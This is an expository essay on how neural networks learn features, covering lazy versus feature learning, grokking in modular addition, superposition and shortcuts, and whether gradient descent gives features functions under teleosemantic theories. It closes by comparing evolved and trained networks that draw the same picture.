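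Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation widely known with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants of it. In one demonstration, a network learned two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. They expressed the family relationships as triples such as "Colin, aunt, Jennifer", and the network had to supply the third term from the first two.

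The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships. The person units fed into six hidden units, and the relationship units fed into another six. Two more hidden layers combined the two groups' outputs, and the output layer again had one unit per person. Because each person had a separate input unit, the input did not show which people shared a nationality or generation.

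After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 possible triples, several of the six person units encoded recognisable features. The first mainly separated English people from Italians, the second represented a person's generation, and the sixth represented the branch of the family. These features make the task easier. For example, someone's father must belong to the generation above, so a unit that encodes generation helps exclude most of the 24 possible answers.

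Most of the other units did not depend on nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the other tree produced similar activations. Learning about one family could therefore help the network with the other. The network answered all four of the remaining triples correctly, although four questions are a very small test. Each person's six activations are an early example of an embedding, a learned list of numbers like those that language models use for words.

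### Learning without new features

Training can also reduce the loss without forming new features. If the weights change only slightly, a network's output is approximately a linear function of the changes:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. For the two-weight network, the approximation is $y \approx 1 + 2(w_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(w_2 - 2)$. After the training step above, it gives 1.425, while the true output is 1.435. The 0.01 difference is the product of the two weight changes, 0.2 × 0.05.

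In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called training "lazy" if the model stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$ until the end. The gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$ then act as a fixed set of features that depends on the random starting weights, and training only determines the coefficient of each feature.

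Whether training is lazy depends largely on the scale of the output. Suppose the small network's output is $\alpha$ times the change in $w_2 h$ since the start of training, and the target is 2. With $\alpha = 1$, $w_2 h$ has to rise by 2, and gradient descent in very small steps takes $h$ from 0.5 to about 1.29. With $\alpha = 100$, $w_2 h$ has to rise by only 0.02, so the network fits the same target with its hidden activation almost unchanged, at about 0.509.

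*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), describes the same effect in a network with 200 hidden units trained to match a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden units' incoming weights grew and turned towards the three directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved.

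Very wide layers can also make training lazy, because small changes in many units add up to a large change in the output. Scaling the final layer's weights in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width can prevent this, because the smaller weights force the hidden units to change more. Researchers call training "rich" or feature learning when hidden activations change substantially.

Networks that start with small weights often learn some features well before others. For example, suppose two copies of the two-weight network start with every weight at 0.1 and have targets of 4 and 1. After ten steps of size 0.1, the first output is 3.29, or 82% of its target, while the second is 0.06, or 6%. Each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor, so growth speeds up as the weights grow, and the first network starts growing faster because its target is larger. Simon and colleagues describe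 the same pattern in larger linear networks like this one, which learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first. This pattern probably also explains why the ordinary networks in Midler and Vazquez's study separated plants from animals before they separated birds from fish.

Lazy training usually produces worse networks. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image classifiers lost accuracy as their training became lazier, until they were no better than some classical linear methods. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compares lazy training with feature learning on XOR, a task where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds. When part of the input range was left out of training, only the feature-learning networks generalised to it. The lazy networks had kept nearly random projections of their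 inputs.

Lazy training can still work well if the starting features are already good. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to the linear regime. The wolf classifier is an extreme case, because its training didn't change the Inception features at all. According to theories that derive a feature's content from its history, the content of a fine-tuned model's features may therefore come mostly from its earlier training, which used a different loss.

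### Adding on a circle

Researchers have identified most of the features in small networks that learn modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Each number was a separate token, so the input contained no information about numerical order. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

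The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by combining rotations. For an angle $w$ per unit, it uses two identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. Adding 9 and 5 starts with their angles, 270° and 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

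The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right. With a single circle, the nearest wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. On a circle of 113 numbers, the difference is less than 0.002. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, makes the right answer stand out more:

| Answer to 9 + 5 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
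|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues' network used five such circles, each with its own frequency. For 433 of its 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency could largely reproduce the unit's activations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The network was therefore using these features, and the rest of the output was mostly noise.

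### Features form before accuracy rises

The network took time to learn this method. It soon fitted every training pair but got most test pairs wrong, and its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the hidden progress by measuring the network's loss when it could use only the five frequencies, and its training loss when it could use everything else.

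| Passes through the data | Loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorises the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay roughly flat | The network comes to rely on the five frequencies even for training pairs, and its weights shrink |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution |

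The sines and cosines formed mainly in the second period, when neither loss changed much. Weight decay favours them because they solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes research that tested this explanation. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, but the general method needs the same size of weights however many pairs there are. A network that has grokked should therefore go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough dataset, and the researchers found that it did.

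The delay between fitting the training data and generalising can be much longer. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on division modulo 97. It fitted its training data within 1,000 steps but generalised only after about 79,000. Adding an auxiliary network shortened the delay more than tenfold. Sheppard and colleagues also note that this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, can occur without weight decay. Other researchers describe grokking as a change from lazy to feature learning, where the network first fits its data with nearly fixed features and later forms better ones.

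Features can keep changing even if the training loss stays almost level well above zero. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31. Over a period chosen in advance, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. The researchers periodically fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs after 6,500 updates, while the networks' own outputs took between 9,631 and 11,665. For a time, therefore, the features held information that the networks were not yet using well.

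The experiment shows that a network can learn features while its loss is flat, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The training method used makes this easier to produce, because it moves the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient is. The same settings also failed to give the full effect in deeper networks with a different width or modulus.

### Why sines and cosines?

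That sines can solve the task does not explain why gradient descent finds them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive them from the training data. Raising the first number by 1 shifts the answer for every second number by 1. Sines and cosines are the patterns that keep their frequency under such a shift, so early in training each frequency in a unit's weights grows or shrinks almost independently of the others. Let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of one frequency in the weights from the two inputs, and $q$ its strength in the outgoing weights. If their phases line up,

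$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx C\,v\,q - \lambda u$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $C$ is a constant. The equations for $v$ and $q$ have the same form. If all three strengths equal $s$, with $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, then $s$ changes at a rate of $s^2 - 0.1s$. A frequency that starts at 0.2 grows, while one that starts at 0.05 shrinks towards zero. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold that a frequency has to pass to survive.

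A small head start is also enough for one frequency to dominate. Without decay, a frequency that starts at 0.1 has not yet doubled by the time one that starts at 0.2 has grown tenfold. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, observed this in networks with 512 units adding modulo 23. Every unit ended up with a single frequency, usually one that started strong and well aligned, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each unit's output also contained errors that depended on its phase, but these mostly cancelled when the network summed the outputs. The network learns sines and cosines because of the task, but the frequency each unit gets depends largely on chance.

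Wang and colleagues tested weight decay by giving 10% of the training pairs random answers. Without decay, the network learned all the training answers, including the random ones, but got none of the test pairs right. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, it got nearly everything right, including the random answers. At 0.0005, it still generalised but no longer reproduced the random answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. Weight decay thus affects which features survive, although the penalty isn't defined in terms of features.

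Periodic features also appear in language models, not just in networks trained on modular addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found them in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answers 98% of sums of two numbers below 100. These models also represent a number's size along a straight direction, which turns the circle formed by the periodic features into a helix. According to *Close enough?* (2026), the helix plays a causal role in how the models add.

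### More features than units

The modular network needs only a few frequencies and has hundreds of units. But language models have to distinguish far more things than they have units in a layer, so superposition is useful. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with five features in a layer of two units. The features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72° apart.

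If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, projecting the activations onto its direction gives a reading of 1. Its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the other two features have readings of −0.81. A ReLU unit with a bias of −0.31 removes all the false readings and leaves 0.69 for feature 1. If features 1 and 2 are both active, each has a reading of 1.31, which is too high but still recognisable.

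The result is worse when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each then has a value of only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, has a value of 0.62. Only feature 2 remains after the ReLU.

Such errors are tolerable if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the five is independently active on 1% of inputs. Then about 48 inputs in 1,000 have exactly one active feature, and only about 1 in 1,000 has more than one. A network that stored just two features at right angles would avoid interference but miss the other three. At least one of those three is active on about 30 inputs in 1,000, so superposition would give a lower loss if the five features matter equally.

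In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks and found that they arranged features as opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons, depending on how rare and important the features were. The example of features 1, 2 and 3 suggests that correlations between features should matter too, since features that often occur together interfere less harmfully as neighbours. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports such an arrangement for months of the year, matching how their features are active together.

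*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) concludes that the small networks prove superposition occurs in at least some situations. For large models, *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. That count is weaker evidence than it appears, because researchers choose how many directions the extraction method looks for. But *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that a layer has enough room, since the number of features it can store and read out linearly can grow exponentially with its number of units.

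### Shortcuts

A feature can lower the loss without matching the concept people wanted the network to learn, as snow did for the wolf classifier. Researchers call such features shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that shortcuts have no agreed formal definition, but that the usual definitions share two conditions: a shortcut is easy to learn, and a network that learns only the shortcut can't do the task in general.

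Backpropagation helps explain why an easy feature can prevent a better one from forming. Every gradient in the two-weight network has the error, $y - t$, as a factor. If a shortcut elsewhere in the network has already raised the output from 1 to 1.9, the error is −0.1 instead of −1, and the gradient for the hidden unit's weight, $w_1$, falls from −2 to −0.2. Gradient descent still adjusts the weight in the same direction, but in steps a tenth as large.

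*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies data in which the intended feature is an XOR of two inputs, neither of which is informative alone, and a simpler feature also correlates with the label. It proves that the network learns the simpler feature first and that this feature eventually suppresses the intended one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that early layers of deep image networks contributed to shortcut learning mostly by encoding the misleading cue, while later layers contributed mostly by losing the intended feature.

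Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. They assigned each class in the ImageNet photograph collection one of 22 JPEG compression settings and recompressed the training images. They varied how often an image got its class's setting instead of a random one, and trained a new network on each version of the data.

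When the settings were entirely random, a probe could identify an image's setting from the network's activations only slightly better than chance. As the correlation between setting and class grew, the probe became more accurate, and so did probes for other properties, such as the make of camera. Strong correlations reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images whose settings matched their classes. Because the researchers controlled the correlation, the probe results are good evidence that it caused the features to form. The difference in accuracy between the two test sets indicates that the network used those features.

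Weaker correlations of this kind occur naturally. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. When Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images selected to strengthen the link between subject and camera settings, differences between cameras interfered more with recognition. Varying the colours of training images, blurring them and converting some to grey made the networks less sensitive to traces of the camera.

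Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to such traces partly explains why some image networks are good at telling generated images from photographs. A feature that is a shortcut for naming objects can therefore be useful evidence for detecting generated images.

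## Whether gradient descent counts as selection

If content depends on functions, a gradient-trained feature can be about something only if training gives it a function. It is fairly easy to argue that an evolved feature has a function, because the search kept some networks and dropped others according to what they did. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network. If that process gives features no functions, a bird classifier's "drake" feature that fires at an empty pond is just varying with ponds, not making a mistake.

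The case for treating gradient descent as a kind of selection starts from the mathematical result that, under some conditions, random mutation and selection change a network's weights in the same way, on average, as gradient descent.

### Mutations that follow the gradient

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analysed a simple evolutionary search. It starts with one network and adds a separate random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. It keeps the mutated network if its loss is no higher. Otherwise it goes back to the original and tries again. The search never calculates a gradient, but if the mutations are small, its average step points straight down the gradient of the loss.

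To see why, let $\nabla L$ be the gradient, which is the list of slopes for all the weights, and let $|\nabla L|$ be its length. A small mutation $\epsilon$ changes the loss by about $\epsilon \cdot \nabla L$. Now split the mutation into a part $z$ along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles hardly affects the loss, so the search keeps it as often in one direction as in the opposite one, and it averages to zero. The part along the gradient also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, but the search keeps only mutations where $z \le 0$. If each rejected mutation counts as a step of zero, the average is

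$$\int_{-\infty}^{0} z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

and the mean change in the weights is

$$\langle \Delta w \rangle = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L}{|\nabla L|}$$

In the two-weight network, with weights of 0.5 and 2 and a target of 2, the gradient was (−2, −0.5), which has a length of about 2.06. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the mean step is 0.04 in the direction opposite to the gradient, or about (0.039, 0.010). Backpropagation with a step size of 0.1 changed the weights by (0.2, 0.05). This is the same direction, and about five mutations cover the same distance on average.

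Single mutations are much less orderly, as three examples show.

| Change to the two weights | New output | New loss (was 0.50) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, −0.05) | 1.17 | 0.34 | Kept |
| (−0.02, 0.15) | 1.03 | 0.47 | Kept |
| (−0.10, 0.10) | 0.84 | 0.67 | Rejected |

The second mutation lowers the first weight, which gradient descent would raise, but the search keeps the mutation because the change in the other weight more than compensates. Whitelam and colleagues show that this random movement has a variance of $\sigma^2/2$ in each weight. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 0.07, which is larger than the mean step. The imbalance grows with network size, because the mean step stays the same length while the random movement adds up over all the weights. With a million weights, the random part of a typical step is about 1,800 times as long as the mean step. The search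 still makes progress over many small mutations, because the mean steps accumulate and the random parts largely cancel.

Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a softer rule, which keeps a mutation that raises the loss by $\Delta L$ with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$. Its mean step is $-(\beta\sigma^2/2)\nabla L$, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. They tested the stricter rule on a network with 90 weights and on one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, both learning to draw a sine curve. When they averaged the weights over many runs that all began from the same starting weights, the result was close to that of gradient descent, but a real search is a single run.

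### Evolution strategies

Other evolutionary methods estimate the gradient deliberately. In a common form of evolution strategies, the search tests pairs of opposite mutations and combines the results:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(w + \sigma\epsilon_i) - L(w - \sigma\epsilon_i)}{2\sigma}\,\epsilon_i$$

Each $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, with mean 0 and variance 1. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises in the direction $\epsilon_i$. Suppose the search tests the two-weight network with $\sigma = 0.1$ and draws the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

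| Direction | Loss after moving forwards | Loss after moving backwards | Slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.274 | 0.769 | −2.475 | (−2.475, −2.475) |
| (1, −1) | 0.370 | 0.673 | −1.515 | (−1.515, 1.515) |

The average of the last column is (−1.995, −0.480), and the true gradient is (−2, −0.5). Two directions are enough here because there are only two weights and the directions are at right angles, but large networks need many more.

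The search then moves the original network against the estimated gradient and discards all the candidates, including the best one. The candidates form a population with random variation, but the next network is not a copy of any of them. A procedure can therefore have a population without selecting in the ordinary sense.

### Limits of the correspondence

The proof covers only small mutations. Suppose both weights in the small network are 0. Both gradients are also 0, so gradient descent never changes the weights. A mutation that raises both weights to 0.1 gives an output of 0.01, which lowers the loss from 2 to 1.98, so the search keeps it. Mutations of a finite size can lower the loss by changing several weights together, even when the slopes for the individual weights don't show that improvement.

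The network's wiring also has to stay the same. NEAT can add a new unit, and a gradient can't adjust the weights of a unit that doesn't exist yet. Whitelam and colleagues exclude such searches, as well as those in which networks exchange parts. The loss also has to be a fixed function of the weights. Picbreeder's users changed their minds about what they wanted while they searched, so they weren't minimizing a single loss.

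Even within these limits, the two procedures treat useless features differently. Plain gradient descent doesn't change the incoming weights of a disconnected unit. In the mutation search, each mutation kept for other reasons also changes these weights at random. After 100 proposed mutations with $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical weight will have moved about 0.7 from its starting value. Stochastic gradient descent doesn't cause this drift either, because its noise comes from the choice of training examples and these weights don't affect the loss on any example.

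### What gradient descent lacks

Gradient descent raised the small network's first weight from 0.5 to 0.7 by changing it in the direction that backpropagation calculated. The network did not outcompete another with a first weight of 0.3, and the method involves no population, offspring or blind variation.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nevertheless argue that training gives internal states functions, because a configuration of weights that reduces prediction error is more likely to persist, just as a trait that increases fitness is. The "crucial disanalogy" they see is that mutation is undirected, while training moves weights towards a lower loss. But they don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

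This argument is incomplete, because a goal for the whole process doesn't yet give a function to any one part. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues adapts an older result from physics about a particle drifting towards lower energy. The weights correspond to the particle's position and the loss to its energy. The particle's position has no function, so descending a gradient isn't enough to create one.

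The lack of copying in gradient descent may matter less than it seems to. Millikan's theory gives a thing a direct function only if it is a copy, or the product of copies, of things that had the relevant effect. The philosopher Jakob Roloff sets out her test for copying in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023). Roughly, B is a copy of A if B resembles A because of how A was, and would have differed if A had. Successive values of a weight come close to passing. The weight of 0.5 became 0.7, but would have become 0.76 if it had been 0.6. Millikan accepts that even the earth's yearly orbit passes this test, so she also requires selection. The relevant trait must have correlated with success across a group that included things without the trait, and this correlation must help explain why the thing exists. Gradient descent fits this condition less well, because the alternative weights never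 existed.

### Retention, and functions for rocks

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that copying is an arbitrary requirement. On Garson's view, a theory of function should separate functions from lucky accidents, explain why a trait exists and allow for malfunction, and it can do this without mentioning copies. Garson defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to the trait being reproduced, or just retained, in preference to others in a population.

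His main example is the brain. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. If both eyes are covered, the cells still respond to both, so disuse alone can't explain the change. The active connections drive out the inactive ones. The connections aren't copied, but the surviving ones are there because they carry visual information.

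Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson replies that scattered rocks don't affect one another's survival, so they are not a population. Neander then suggests a pile in which the harder rocks grind down the softer ones. Garson answers with a measure called linkage, the share of all possible pairs whose members affect each other's survival. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, so linkage is 0.4. When several nerve endings compete for one muscle fibre and only one can stay, linkage is close to 1.

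Roloff points out that a pile of three rocks, each touching the other two, has a linkage of exactly 1. He also cites another critic's example of a machine that shakes rocks in a container until the soft ones turn to dust. Peter Schulte has proposed that members of a population must harm one another's chances by doing something that improves their own. Roloff replies that predators and their prey would then form one population, and that two neurons also compete with other cells and even with rival animals. Another difficulty is that retention preserves almost every property of a thing, so it explains why a particular rock is still here but not why one trait spread and another didn't.

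These cases show that Garson's definition of a population is too loose, but they leave open whether the kitten's connections have functions. Roloff allows that retention might produce borderline functions.

### Competition inside a network

Goldstein and Levinstein focused on the missing randomness, but on Garson's theory the lack of rivals is a more serious problem. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, says that selection among connections requires them to affect one another's survival, but doesn't strictly require them to form at random. Garson calls it construction when two neurons often fire together and the connection between them simply grows stronger. Construction can amplify an existing function but not create a new one. A weight that rises from 0.5 to 0.7 because its gradient is negative looks like construction.

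However, the weights in a network affect one another, because their updates all depend on the same error. As with shortcuts, when other units bring the small network's output to within 0.1 of its target, the upward push on the first weight falls from 2 to 0.2. Suppose weight decay also pulls each weight towards zero at half its size, which is far stronger than usual. The pull on a weight of 0.5 is 0.25, which is weaker than the first push but stronger than the second, so the weight grows before the other units reduce the error and shrinks afterwards. Something similar happened in the modular addition network, where weight decay removed the memorised solution once the network could compute the answers with the five frequencies.

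There is therefore a better case for calling the units of such a network a population than for calling scattered rocks one, and the units' linkage is high because they all contribute to the same output. But the linkage of Roloff's three rocks is also high, so a defender of Garson would have to say what else makes the units a population. The case is even weaker without weight decay or some other limit, because a unit that loses influence over the error can then keep its weights indefinitely.

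Some training also selects among behaviours. In reinforcement learning, a language model can produce several answers to a question, and training then makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Garson holds that reinforcing one behaviour over others is enough to give it a function. On his view, drug taking could acquire a function even if the addict's synapses changed only by construction, with no selection among them. A model's answers could likewise have functions even if its individual weights did not.

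### Verdicts on weights and features

Under Millikan's theory, a trained weight has no direct function, but it may have a derived one. Roloff prefers to explain learning in brains through derived functions. The brain's learning mechanism evolved to strengthen connections that lead to successful behaviour, and each connection it strengthens inherits a function from it. The corresponding mechanism in a network is the training code. Programmers copy this code because the networks it trains work well, so the code can have the direct function of lowering the loss. The weights it sets can then inherit functions from that direct function.

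It can be unclear where a derived function comes from. Garson gives the example of a brain area that responds to written words, which might inherit its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, one for communicating, or one for tracking correlations. The wolf classifier has the same problem. If its training code has the function of fitting whatever labels it receives, "snow" fit the 20 photographs as well as "wolf" did. If the function is to produce what the engineers want, the choice between them depends on the engineers' intentions.

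Direct functions could still arise when people copy a whole model because of what it does. But copying preserves useless features along with useful ones, so a feature would not get a function just by being in a popular model.

The question is easier to settle on Shea's theory, because learning from feedback can itself give something a function, without copying or competition. A single weight is usually only part of the mechanism that produces an answer. A trained feature has content if the network uses the feature's correlation with something to get answers right.

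In lazy training, a network's features stay close to those produced by its random starting weights, and the network learns how much influence to give each one. Training then explains why such a feature matters, but not why it responds as it does. Other features left over from the starting weights never gain any influence.

| Source of functions | Trained weight | Trained feature in use | Random feature in use | Random feature never used |
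|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (Millikan, direct) | No, unless people copy the model for its effects | No, with the same exception | No, with the same exception | No |
| Inheritance from the training code (Millikan, derived) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its outgoing weights | No |
| Retention over rivals (Garson) | Only if it competed with other weights | Only if it competed with other features | Only if it competed with other features | No |
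| Learning from feedback (Shea) | Usually only as part of a larger mechanism | Yes | Yes | No |

The theories agree only about the random feature that nothing uses. They can disagree even about two networks with identical weights. In the simplest mutation search, the original and its mutant compete for a single place, so Garson could say that selection occurred. Gradient descent might reach the same weights without producing a mutant. On a theory that requires real rivals, the features found by mutation search would have functions, but the same features found by gradient descent might not.

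That difference seems too large to depend on whether mutants were discarded, and Garson's own argument can be used against it. In a gradient-trained network, a weight's effect on the output explains its value, but its effect on the chip's temperature does not. The weight can also fail on new inputs. If requiring copying was arbitrary, perhaps requiring a population is too.

Garson keeps the restriction to exclude cases such as a leaking laboratory hose whose poisonous gas knocks out every scientist who tries to mend it. The leak persists because of this effect, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Gradient descent does more than let a weight persist. It changes the weight according to whether a slightly different value would do better, which is the same comparison as in selection, except that the alternative is never built. A theory could reasonably count that as selection, but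 it would need another condition to exclude the drifting particle, which also moves towards whatever nearby position has lower energy. One candidate is Shea's requirement that a system produce its outcome across a range of inputs.

### How use begins

All of these accounts start from features that already have effects. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that this leaves the origin of representation unexplained. Teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system whose later parts already use the state to guide behaviour. Using it to explain how a system first came to represent anything assumes the organised use that needs explaining. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication.

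Wu's question is about a state that is directed at something, that later processes use according to what it is about, and that the system itself can treat as wrong. Wu accepts that natural selection presupposes no representations, but locates the problem in the organised use that makes a state eligible for content. An adequate theory would have to describe the earlier system without assuming that it already represents anything, and use that description to explain how it came to represent things.

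In a trained network, we can trace step by step how a feature begins to be used. In the two-weight network with an initial outgoing weight of 0, the hidden activation varied with the input but did not affect the output until the first training step raised the outgoing weight to 0.1. The output was then 0.05, the gradient for the incoming weight was (0.05 − 2) × 0.1 = −0.195, and the next step raised that weight from 0.5 to about 0.52.

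From then on, training changes the unit's response because of its effect on the output. This description mentions only weights, activations and errors, so it doesn't assume that anything represents. Larger networks follow a similar course. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiments, for example, hidden activations contained the information needed for new sums well before the networks used it fully. Training therefore explains how organised use can arise where there was none, which is the step Wu says teleosemantics takes for granted.

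Wu would reply that a physical description still doesn't explain why the resulting states count as representations. A defender of teleosemantics can answer that to represent something is just to be used in this way and have this history, so nothing more needs explaining. Someone who rejects that answer disagrees with the theory's definition of representation, and no training record could settle that disagreement.

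Two parts of Wu's problem are harder to dismiss. During training, an error changes the weights, but the loss that measures the error is part of the training procedure, not the network. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network may have no mechanism that registers its output as wrong. Whether the network meets Wu's third condition then depends on whether the training procedure counts as part of the system.

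People also supply the targets. The people who labelled the photographs could already think about wolves, and people wrote the text that language models learn to predict. Even for the agents that evolved to catch falling blocks, experimenters chose which blocks the agents should catch. Training can show how a network comes to use a state, but it takes place in a world that already contains representations, whereas the first organisms to represent anything had no one to supply their targets.

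## Evolved and trained networks with the same output compared

Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair evolved on Picbreeder, and the other learned by gradient descent to copy the evolved network's picture. In their main example, a skull, the two pictures look identical, but the hidden units that produce them look different.

### One skull, two networks

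NEAT produces irregular wiring, with connections that skip several layers. To give both networks the same architecture, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a conventional layered one that performs exactly the same computation. In a layered network, each unit can receive input from every unit in the layer before it. They added units that pass a value along unchanged wherever a connection skipped layers, and set the weight to zero wherever the evolved network had no connection.

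Kumar and colleagues then built a second network with the same layers and the same mixture of activation functions, gave it new random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps on the 65,536 pixels of the evolved picture. The loss was the squared error in each pixel's colour. They call the method SGD, although every step used all the pixels, so the gradient was exact rather than estimated from a sample.

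In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output. Some units match the skull's outline, while others match its eyes, nose or mouth. Only 24 units have a pattern that doesn't already appear in an earlier layer. The trained network's hidden units show fine, irregular patterns, and the left and right halves don't match until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight controls how wide the mouth opens and another closes one eye. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and usually breaks its symmetry. The published examples are the best from each network, but the researchers also released the results for every weight.

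The same contrast appears in two other pictures. In the evolved butterfly network, the wings still match when the weights change, while the trained network encodes the two wings separately. The evolved apple network handles background, fruit and stem in separate units, and changing a single weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained version, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem, and the stem's colour shifts with the background.

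### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a fractured entangled representation (FER). A representation is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms where one would do. It is entangled if mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), which stores each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart.

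A simple face illustrates the difference. Suppose a network should draw dark eyes at $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$. It could do this in either of two ways:

$$\text{unified: } e^{-50(|x| - 0.5)^2} \qquad \text{fractured: } e^{-50(x + 0.5)^2} + e^{-50(x - 0.5)^2}$$

The two formulas give almost exactly the same picture, so a loss that depends only on the picture barely distinguishes them. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the unified formula moves both eyes outwards, but the fractured formula needs two separate changes to do this. If the part that draws the left eye also helped to draw the jaw, the network would be entangled as well as fractured, and moving that eye would bend the jaw.

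Changing one number in the fractured formula moves one eye and nothing else, which could look as orderly as the evolved skull's wink. So an orderly response to a weight change is evidence that a network is factored, but doesn't show that it is unified. The symmetrical patterns in the evolved network's early layers are better evidence that it is unified.

The two halves of the skull picture nearly match, so the trained network could in principle have learned the symmetry from it. But one still picture contains no evidence that a jaw can open, so the evolved network's weight for opening the mouth must come from the history of the search or from chance. Kumar and colleagues point out that UFR is therefore different from compression, because the smallest network that draws the skull might have no such weight.

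### Testing the comparison

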